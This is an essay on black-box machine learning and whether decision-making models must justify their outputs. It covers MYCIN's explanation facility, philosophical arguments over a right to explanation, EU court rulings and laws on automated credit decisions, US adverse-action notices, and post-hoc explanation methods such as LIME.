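# Black-box machine learning and the demand that models justify their outputs

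## What makes a model a black box, and what people ask of it

In machine learning, a model is a program that turns facts about a case into an output, such as a score or a label, using a formula that a computer has fitted to past examples. A model is a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, because it is secret, too complex, or both. Lenders use models to score applicants for credit, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. More recently, public agencies and hospitals have begun to rely on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, for help with similarly important decisions. Critics object that no model should settle a decision about a person unless somebody can say why it produced its output. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "why" means, and people have meant several things by it.

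### Written rules and learned weights

In an older kind of program, people write the rules. Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections, using hundreds of rules they had drawn from medical experts. Translated into English, one rule is roughly: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, of strength 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

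In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe what a physician could do with such rules. When MYCIN asked whether an infection began in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program then printed its current goal (to find the organism's category), the facts it already had, and the rule that connected them. Typing WHY again moved the explanation up one goal. Typing HOW and the number of a fact displayed the rules behind that fact, or the reply "You said so". The mechanism was simple. The builders had assembled every rule from a stock of 60 components, each with its own English template, and the program recorded every goal and rule it tried, so it could explain a result by printing part of that record.

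A learned model has no such record to print. Suppose a lender wants to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. Nobody writes a rule about debts or late payments. An engineer chooses a general form for the formula and supplies the files of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid. A procedure then adjusts the numbers in the formula, called weights, until its estimates come as close as it can get them to what happened. In one of the simplest forms, logistic regression, the formula is

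log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where p is the estimated chance of repaying, each x is a fact about the applicant, each w is the weight on that fact, and b is a constant. A person can read this. A negative weight on late payments means that one more late payment lowers the estimate, if nothing else changes. A neural network chains many such sums together: the results of one layer, after a further bending of the numbers, become the inputs to the next. A weight in the middle of the chain multiplies a quantity that nobody has named and that may correspond to nothing a lender would recognise. Ordinary training reduces error and does nothing to make those quantities meaningful to a reader.

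Size makes the problem worse. A person doing one multiplication a second could work through 2,000 weights in just over half an hour, though getting the right number this way wouldn't give them a reason for it. Ten million weights would take nearly four months without sleep, and language models have billions.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) defines a model as transparent, in the strictest sense, if a person can take its inputs and weights and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. A large decision tree fails that test, as does a linear formula with thousands of terms, and a small neural network might do better than either. Even short formulas can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight that connects vaccination with flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. An interpretable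 model is one simple enough in form that a person can read how it reaches each output, so each model has to be judged individually rather than by its type.

### Three sources of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm works. The distinction matters because the reasons call for different remedies.

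A model can be a black box because a company or state agency keeps its workings secret, to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the system. Lipton reports that the American company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason for the choice. Its analysts can therefore read the formula, but applicants cannot, because FICO does not publish it. Publishing the formula would remove this kind of opacity but lead to more gaming, since applicants can improve some of the inputs without becoming any likelier to repay. For instance, they can improve their debt ratio by requesting a larger credit line and spending no more than before.

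A model can also be a black box to people who lack technical skill. Most people cannot read code or a table of regression weights, so many applicants would not understand a published formula without teaching or an adviser who can read it for them.

The remaining source of opacity is complexity that even experts cannot follow. The engineers who built a large neural network have the code and every weight but cannot explain why it produced a given output, so disclosure and education don't help much. Most of the theoretical dispute concerns this kind of opacity, but many practical complaints concern secrecy, and it is easy to mistake a company's decision not to disclose for a technical limit.

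### What a refused applicant might ask

Suppose a lender's model puts a loan applicant's chance of repaying at 0.40, compared with an average of 0.70 for all applicants. The lender approves anyone who reaches 0.50, so it refuses her, and she asks why.

She may want an explanation, meaning an account of what led the model to 0.40. One common kind, feature attribution, assigns each fact in her file a share of the 0.30 gap between her estimate and the average. A correct explanation can reveal a bad reason for the output. For example, if a clerk copied somebody else's default into her record and this lowered the estimate, a correct explanation would include that default.

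Or she may want a justification, meaning reasons that show the estimate is right or the refusal is permissible, whatever led to it. The clerk's mistake explains the refusal but removes its justification. It is also possible to justify a refusal without explaining the estimate behind it. Suppose the lender shows that about four in ten past applicants with estimates near 0.40 repaid, and that lending at those odds loses money. This partly justifies the refusal, at least as a policy, but does not explain what caused her particular estimate.

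Builders of expert systems noticed this difference early. Swartout (1981), in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs*, observed that a program which translates its own code into English can give an adequate account of what it did, but not of why that was reasonable. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, met the same limit when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule forbade the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. MYCIN could display the rule but did not contain the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey distinguished making clear what someone does not understand from "vindicating, showing to be right or lawful". The physicians, too, very often could not say why the rules they followed were correct.

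Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A doctor who used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Here, a true explanation of the output shows that acting on it would be unjustified.

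The applicant's third possible request is for recourse, or what she could change. The relevant gap is now the 0.10 between her estimate and the threshold, and the best explanation may be useless to her. If a short credit history accounts for most of her low estimate, all she can do is wait. A counterfactual explanation would help her more, because it describes a small change to her file that would have raised the estimate to 0.50. The lender may like that answer less, since the easiest change could be one of the manoeuvres that improve a score without changing the risk.

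Finally, she may ask whether she would get the same answer again. This property, called repeatability, means that a system gives consistent results when it is run again on the same case. A fixed formula will normally return 0.40 however often the lender runs it. But if a language model returns 0.40 for her application on Monday and 0.52 on Tuesday, she is refused one day and approved the next on the same facts. No explanation of Monday's figure alone would reveal this inconsistency.

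### From expert systems to explainable AI

According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the MYCIN project's own history, the system's only explanation facility in 1973 was a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in English. Even the later version could not explain everything. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only the order in which people had entered them. Clancey's analysis implies that if a physician wondered why a question about alcoholism came before one about steroids, the answer would be just that rule 535 comes before rule 543.

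Statisticians, meanwhile, were arguing about whether readable models deserved their prestige. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided his profession into two cultures. One, which he said included 98% of statisticians, assumes a formula for how nature generates the data and draws conclusions from the formula's weights. The other treats nature's mechanism as unknown and judges a model by how well it predicts cases held back from training. Breiman belonged to the second and favoured random forests, in which a hundred or so decision trees, each grown with some randomness, vote on the answer. He gave a single tree A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and a forest F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. On the records of 155 hepatitis patients, logistic regression misclassified 17.4% and a forest 12.3%. Predicting survival for everyone would have misclassified 20.6%.

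Breiman did not think the F he gave random forests for interpretability was a strong objection to them. He wrote that the goal was accurate information, and that a simple formula was only one way to get it. He got information from the forest by scrambling one variable at a time and measuring how much the error rose. This method is an early relative of the post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure explains an opaque model's output afterwards.

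In one of the replies the journal printed, the statistician David Cox pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions very different from those in the data, and that such predictions are more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. In another, Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), challenged the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. He had built a scorecard with 162 weights that slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 on the test data. His clients insisted on formulas they could interpret, and lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve them before use. Hoadley admitted that the result might not carry over to other data, and he gave no figures for the margin. Still, his reply shows that the two camps disagreed about a factual question, how much accuracy people lose by using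 a readable model, as well as about what to value.

By 2016 "interpretability" had become a common selling point for models, and Lipton complained that the word had no agreed technical meaning. Some researchers meant that a person could see how the model works, while others meant that it came with useful commentary, which might reveal nothing about its mechanism. They also wanted interpretability for different reasons, from trust and fairness to the hope of finding causes. Lipton suggested that these reasons all reflected a mismatch between a model's score on test data and what people care about when they use it.

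The complaint still applies ten years later. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed new methods, but only 11% formally defined what the explanations were supposed to achieve. The researchers used a language model to read the papers, and it agreed with them on 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. The 11% figure is therefore imprecise, but the errors would have to be much larger for such definitions to actually be common.

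The largest organised response came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. It planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes eleven teams building systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. Some teams modified neural networks to make their internal features easier to interpret, others worked on interpretable models, and others experimented on a black box from outside to infer a simpler approximation of it. The programme's graph of accuracy against explainability, with neural networks at one end and decision trees at the other, illustrated the trade-off that Hoadley had disputed but was not based on measurements.

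DARPA also listed questions it wanted users to be able to answer, including "Why did you do that?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" These suit the users it had in mind, such as an intelligence analyst sifting recommendations or an operator sending out an autonomous vehicle, who choose whether to rely on a system. The loan applicant has no such choice and, unlike the analyst, has an interest in whether the decision was fair to her.

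### The standard objection

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, makes the critics' case against language models that inform bail decisions, benefit assessments and medical triage. He argues that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model, so a person who challenges the explanation is challenging the approximation rather than the model. He also argues that a list of influential inputs does not show whether the reasoning is defensible. An explanation that exactly matched what the model did would answer the first complaint but not the second.

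Put as an argument, the general objection runs:

1. A decision that seriously affects a person is acceptable only if whoever makes it can give the reasons for it.
2. The model has one stable output for that person's case.
3. Where that output settles the decision, the reasons for the decision are whatever led the model to the output.
4. In a black box, nobody can follow what led to the output.
5. No account that a separate procedure produces afterwards can make good the gap.

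Therefore black boxes should not settle decisions that seriously affect people.

Researchers who build post-hoc explanations deny premise 5. Those who trust tested accuracy deny premise 1, or deny premise 3 and offer the test record as the reason, as the lender did with its four in ten. Critics rarely state premise 2. People who put repeatability first reply that nobody should assume premise 2, especially for a language model, though showing it to be false would hardly support the black box.

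Advocates of interpretable models accept the whole argument and replace the black box, so they must show that a readable model can do the job. Leonelli doubts that this is still possible everywhere, since no decision tree can do what a language model does. He proposes that experts draw up a network of variables and probabilities in advance. The language model would turn documents into values for the variables, and the network would do the reasoning. He concedes that the translation step is unsolved, so if the language model misread the applicant's file, the mistake would still occur inside a black box.

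Premise 1 does not specify how much it requires. As Lipton points out, a loan officer who gives reasons does not reveal how their brain works. Few people would call the officer's decision unacceptable because of this. If the officer's stated reasons are enough, premise 1 requires something closer to justification than to explanation, and premise 3, which equates reasons with causes, becomes hard to defend.

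## The view that people are owed reasons for decisions about them

Premise 1 of the standard objection, that serious decisions about people require reasons, needs an argument, even though it can seem obvious. English and American juries send people to prison without giving reasons, and few people think this makes their verdicts unacceptable. Philosophers disagree about whether the premise holds, and the laws that adopt some version of it differ in what they entitle a person to learn.

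### The argument from self-advocacy

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for rating schoolteachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. The formula was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. (Teachers in Houston later fought a similar system in court.) Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) compares the teachers to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without telling him the charge. Because K. does not know the rules, he cannot follow them or show that he has followed them.

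Vredenburgh starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights, in which a right limits what decision-makers may do. To establish a right to explanation, she has to show that it protects an important and widely shared interest against a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burdens it imposes.

She means an interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to present one's interests and values to decision-makers and pursue them under an institution's rules. She divides it into representation, agency and accountability. Representation is having some say in the rules. Agency is planning ahead to meet them, as when someone spends years earning a qualification that a job requires. Accountability is making institutions correct their mistakes and unfair decisions. Agency depends on accountability, since there is little point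 in building up a credit record for years if a clerk's error can wipe it out and nobody will correct the error.

Self-advocacy matters more in some settings than in others, and Vredenburgh's argument concerns institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and in which some have authority over others. She includes private firms that control important goods. She argues that both the fairness and the legitimacy of these institutions depend on self-advocacy. Most people think punishment is legitimate only if the offender had a chance to obey the rule, and K. had no such chance. Competition for scarce goods is unfair if only some competitors can find out what the rules reward.

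Opacity threatens this interest, but evidence of wrongdoing might protect it as well as explanations would, and with less burden. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer turned him down. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. The leaked score was apparently enough for his father to complain to the federal agency that handles employment discrimination. But Vredenburgh points out that the father was a retired lawyer. Most people with the same information would not have seen its significance. Similarly, somebody who learns that an employer rejected her over a credit score is unlikely to know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that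 it is a doubtful one. To object, she needs to know the employer's reason for using the score.

Vredenburgh concludes that institutions owe people two kinds of explanation, both stated in terms of rules. The first, which she calls a normative explanation, gives the rule and the main reasons for it. It attempts to justify the rule, and although the reasons may be bad, stating them lets other people challenge them. This kind of explanation serves representation and accountability. The second, a causal explanation, is needed for agency. It describes what generally causes the outcome the institution is looking for, such as repaying a loan. She does not usually require institutions to explain what led the model to a particular estimate.

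Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because its model put her chance of repaying at 0.40. Under Vredenburgh's proposal, she would learn the lender's general rule, its reasons for the rule, and what tends to make borrowers reliable, but not how each fact in her file contributed to the 0.40. Vredenburgh thinks this has an advantage, because advice about causes encourages people to acquire the qualities that matter rather than manipulate stand-ins for them. But the applicant would not learn from a general account that a clerk had copied somebody else's default into her record.

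Her main example of general rules correcting individual mistakes is an Australian system for detecting overpaid welfare benefits. The system divided a person's yearly income evenly across the year's fortnights. Suppose a seasonal worker earned 26,000 dollars in half the year, at 2,000 a fortnight, and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would assign the worker 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, even those without earnings, and might then demand repayment of benefits that had been rightly claimed. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could identify the error in their own debt notices without an explanation of their particular case. This is a good example for secret rules, but the rule was a single division that anyone could understand once it was public, and a neural network has no comparable rule to publish.

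### What the right would cost

Complicated procedures are difficult to explain to the people they affect, because an accurate account will be too hard for most of them to use and a simple one may leave out what they need. An institution could tailor an account to each person, but only by collecting a lot of information about everyone and recording the details of every decision. Vredenburgh accepts that this would cost too much. She proposes instead that institutions describe their rules in general terms and that people have access to free help from experts and advocates who can apply the description to their case.

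Indiana's attempt to automate welfare decisions shows why she adds the experts. Claimants received notices with the phrase "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature or document was missing. An expert who deals with many claimants can also notice patterns that no individual claimant could. If people like Behm all took their rejections to the same adviser, the adviser might see that one test was excluding them.

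For a neural network, the high-level rules would have to come from a post-hoc method, such as training a simpler model to imitate the original. Vredenburgh would let institutions keep making decisions with the complex model and explain them with the simple one, and calls such explanations "both possible and cheap". This is the weakest step in the argument, because it is open to Leonelli's complaint that someone who challenges an approximation is not challenging the model. Vredenburgh considers the worry that simple accounts will give people an illusion of understanding, and answers that free experts can handle many of the difficult cases. But an expert who has only the approximation is in much the same position as the applicant.

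She limits what can be left to experts, though. When the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to, she would forbid opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply. When it distributes benefits people compete for, a more abstract account may be enough, provided all the competitors are about equally well informed. When little is at stake, the right does not apply. So she would side with advocates of interpretable models on welfare and criminal penalties, and often with makers of post-hoc explanations on hiring.

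### Algorithms and ordinary institutions

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, object that supporters of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for comparable decisions in social and scientific policy, and that nothing justifies drawing the line there. A health authority, for instance, may use average trial results to choose the age at which free cancer screening begins. Some people just below that age would have benefited, but hardly anyone thinks the authority owes each of them an explanation of how the statistics apply to their own body. It is then unclear why a lender with equally good statistics should owe its applicants more.

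Vredenburgh has a fairly good reply, because she applies the right to any institution that depends on self-advocacy for its fairness, including those that use no algorithms, as in *The Trial*. She would require little more of the lender than the health authority already provides, which is a rule and the reasons for it. She also notes that ordinary institutions already have such duties. American agencies must publish their reasons for a proposed rule before they invite comments on it, and British government guidance on workplace discipline calls for clear rules and a record of the reasons for any action.

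The objection is stronger against laws that apply only to automated decisions. Under the European rules described below, applicants may demand an explanation if a computer rejects their loan application, but not if a loan officer rejects it on a hunch.

Karlan and Kugelberg also argue that, although an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would reveal an unjustified decision, such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. An auditor might find the bad decisions without applicants receiving explanations, so it is not a complete answer to say that nobody knows in advance whether theirs is one of the rare cases. American discrimination law works partly in this way, as Vredenburgh acknowledges. If an employer hires members of a protected group at less than about four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, the disparity counts as evidence of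 discrimination and the employer has to justify its procedure.

However, this kind of auditing only detects errors that form a pattern. A stranger's default recorded by mistake in one applicant's file produces no pattern, and the applicant is the person best placed to recognise that the default is not hers. The case for individual explanations is therefore strongest for isolated factual mistakes, and how much explanation it justifies depends on how common those mistakes are, which is an empirical question.

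Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that the right could deliver what its supporters want. She argues that the kind of explanation that would serve their purposes is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems, and she recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. If she is right about the difficulty, Vredenburgh would have to forbid many high-stakes systems that Taylor could still permit. They would then disagree about whether good outcomes overall can compensate someone who has no way to respond to a bad one.

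Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which concern both what decision-makers find out and how they act on it, and that automated systems sometimes lead them to violate these duties. On this view, the burden of understanding falls on the lender before it falls on the applicant. If a lender cannot tell whether its model gave weight to an irrelevant fact, it may have failed to consider the applicant properly, and sending her a clear letter afterwards would not repair that failure.

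### The GDPR and the meaning of a decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the best-known legal version of the demand. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

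Neither article mentions an explanation of an individual decision. Recital 71 does, but it is part of the regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation and does not itself create rights. As Taylor notes, lawyers therefore disputed whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, has since resolved much of that dispute in two cases about credit scores.

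The earlier case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned who makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score for how likely a person is to meet future payments and supplies it to lenders. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told OQ the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose the weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

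On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the law, because the lender would have had to explain to OQ a method it did not know, while the agency, which knew the method, would have had no duty to explain it. The law firm Bristows writes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the Court also read Article 22(1) as a general prohibition, which protects people whether or not they invoke it.

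The ruling did not make every credit score unlawful. MediaLaws explains in *The Schufa ruling* that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for using it. The test is also hard for applicants to use in practice, because whether Article 22 covers a score depends on how heavily the lender relied on it, which applicants normally cannot see.

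### The ten-euro contract

The later case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

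The company had disclosed very little. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found this insufficient. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, but the city refused, saying the company had met its obligation, although the company had disclosed nothing more since the ruling. CK sued again. By then there were clear signs that the company had told her something untrue. The score it had sent her indicated very good credit, but the assessment behind the original refusal had treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month.

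The court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information CK needed. The expert's list included the personal data that went into each factor (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also said the company should provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

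On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data to reach the result. The Court derived this right from the right to contest a decision, because people cannot contest a decision effectively if they do not understand what led to it. This reasoning is close to the accountability part of Vredenburgh's argument. But the Court required the company to explain how it had used CK's data, which goes beyond the general rules that Vredenburgh considers sufficient.

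The GDPR requires information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language. The Court held that handing over an algorithm or other complex formula does not meet that standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. A company also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

As a simpler approach, the Court suggested that the Viennese court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Software can produce such a counterfactual explanation by searching for changes to the input that alter the output, without revealing the company's formula. The explanation would help CK if the decisive fact was something she could change or correct. It could also be useful for facts she could not change. If the company had to report whether a man with the same record would have received a different result,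 the answer could be evidence of discrimination, even though it would not help her get a phone contract. The explanation's usefulness therefore depends heavily on who chooses which variations to report, and the judgment sets no rule for that.

The word "actually" in the Court's formula means that the explanation must accurately describe the procedure used, so a plausible account of the score is not enough. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one the company showed CK, the company has to explain the difference. The Viennese court had worried that without some means of checking, any company could supply false information undetected.

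The CJEU held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because a member state cannot decide in advance how to balance these interests in every case.

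According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court does not decide the underlying dispute. That was left to the court in Vienna, more than five years after the federal court first ruled in CK's favour over a contract worth 120 euros a year. Few people would persist for so long, which lends some support to Vredenburgh's insistence on free advocates.

### Newer rights in Europe, and the American notice

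A borrower refused credit in the EU may now be able to use two further provisions. One is the recast Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose rules member states must apply from 20 November 2026. The other is the right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. The table compares these laws with the GDPR.

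| Law | When the duty arises | What the person can learn | Means of challenge in the same provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A significant decision rests solely on automated processing | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a right to contest |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | An assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | A chance to give her view, and a review of the assessment and the decision |
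| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a significant decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and she considers the effect on her health, safety or fundamental rights adverse | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit, by any method | The specific principal reasons | None |

The GDPR and the credit directive deal with the causes of a decision and connect them to a means of challenge. The directive is broader in one respect, because it also covers an applicant whose file a loan officer has read alongside a score, and she does not have to prove that the officer relied heavily on the score. Article 86 is closer to a demand for reasons, since the main elements of a decision can include considerations the computer never processed. The American duty concerns only causes. None of the four provisions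 requires the lender to show that its reasons are good, or specifies what would oblige it to change its answer.

Article 86, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers most of the uses listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, including assessing creditworthiness. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which Article 86 does not spell out. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc predicts that the right will have limited practical effect alongside its equivalent in the GDPR. That seems especially likely for credit, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

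It is also uncertain when Article 86 will start to have a practical effect. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual from Austria's Sozialministerium, told consumers that the article would apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the main rules for the systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which stays on the general timetable, so formally the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

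Article 86 may not yet have much practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the part of Chapter III that classifies systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no credit model has that status until December 2027. Another amendment may limit Article 86 for longer. Under the new Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was already in use before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the amendment would let a private lender keep using an old scoring system, without redesigning it, and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since the accompanying recital is mostly about the burdens on companies that supply such systems.

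The American duty raises fewer questions of this kind because it applies whether a computer or a loan officer makes the decision, so it avoids Karlan and Kugelberg's complaint about singling out automated decisions. Vredenburgh cites it as an example of a stricter duty for a high-stakes good, since it covers every refusal, whereas an employer has to justify its hiring only when there is evidence of discrimination. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender has to name the factors that were actually responsible for a refusal and cannot say merely that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

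The lender need not say much about its reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B allows it to write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short or how long would have been enough. The applicant with the estimate of 0.40 might receive a notice citing the length of her credit history and her late payments. If she had always paid on time, the mention of late payments could alert her to an error in her record. She would not learn from the notice what would have raised the estimate to 0.50, or why the lender thinks a short history makes a person less likely to repay.

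The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a scorecard awards points for each factor. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. The two methods can produce different main reasons. Suppose she has 10 points for credit history and 20 for existing debts. If all applicants average 30 and 35, her shortfalls are 20 and 15, and the main reason is her credit history. If those who only just passed average 18 and 34, her shortfalls are 8 and 14, and the main reason is her debts. Either notice would be lawful and true of the same scorecard. A neural network does not award points for each factor, so a lender that uses one needs a separate procedure to work out what each factor contributed before it can write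 the notice.

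## The view that an opaque model can be explained after the fact

A lender whose neural network refuses an applicant can try to explain the refusal by running a second program on the network, without changing the network itself. The program might give the network altered copies of the applicant's file, record how its estimate changes, and work out which facts lowered it. Researchers who build such programs reject premise 5 of the standard objection, that no explanation from a separate procedure can make up for a model nobody can understand. Even Leonelli, who thinks these researchers are wrong, calls post-hoc explanation the dominant approach to opacity.

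### The case for keeping the black box

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued that engineers should choose the model and the explanation separately. An engineer who may use only readable models has to give up any pattern too complicated for a reader, and in some tasks those patterns matter a great deal. For example, a short list of rules for judging whether a sentence is favourable could not cover the vocabulary, and would also have to handle phrases such as "not bad". If a separate program supplies the explanation, the engineer can use whichever model predicts best.

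Many of these programs need only the model's outputs, so they work on any model. A lender that replaces a random forest with a neural network can keep the same form of notice, and an auditor can compare the two models in the same terms. The explanation can also use different units from the model. Many text models turn words into long lists of numbers that a reader can't interpret, but a program can delete words and report which deletions changed the output.

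People also differ in how much detail they can use. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who analysed 29,050. A readable model fixes the amount of detail in advance, whereas a post-hoc method could explain the same estimate to the applicant in one sentence and to a regulator in several pages.

They conceded that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics requires an exact explanation, and that a readable model is preferable if it is just as accurate. A readable model may be just as accurate for credit scoring, if Hoadley's scorecard was typical. Their argument is stronger for images, sound and text.

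Critics reply that a post-hoc explanation is only an approximation. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring 2025) quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, making the model unnecessary. This seems right about explanations of a whole model. But an explanation of one estimate only has to match the model on files much like the applicant's, and a short formula may do that well even if no short formula matches the model on every file.

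Hatherley and colleagues add, much as Lipton did about loan officers, that people rely on experts whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements. This comparison supports after-the-fact explanation less than it seems to. In their own example, a manager rejects a proposal, citing lack of budget, but is really worried about how it would affect his or her role. Lack of budget may be a good reason, but finding the money would not change the decision. Similarly, an applicant given a plausible but wrong explanation of a model's refusal may pay off a debt and be refused again.

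*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends approximate explanations in science, where researchers use a model to learn about something else, such as a disease. A rough explanation can suggest a hypothesis for them to test. But a loan applicant is asking about the lender's model itself, so an explanation that describes borrowers well and the model badly is of little use to her.

Researchers have tested whether after-the-fact explanations match the models and whether they help people make decisions, with mixed results. One difficulty is that every method requires its user to make choices that can change the explanation.

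### LIME: a simple model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain how a model classified a message, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words missing and runs the black box on each. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Then it selects a small number of words, up to a limit K, and fits a linear formula g that predicts the black box's outputs from the presence or absence of those words. The fitting procedure minimises

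Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original, z is an altered copy, f is the black box, D is a measure of distance, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls as it becomes less similar to the original. The weights in g are the explanation. With 5,000 copies, explaining one output of a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining an image network's output took about ten minutes per picture.

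The best example in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, is a model that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-back messages correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test score didn't reveal this problem, but anyone who read the explanation could see that the model would probably fail on other data.

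The user first has to choose the units of the explanation. For photographs, LIME normally greys out patches. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no list of patches can express that. LIME's linear form can also mislead. When Ribeiro and colleagues explained why a neural network read "This is not bad" as favourable, "not" and "bad" both received positive weights because only the combination was favourable, so a reader might conclude that the network treats "bad" as praise.

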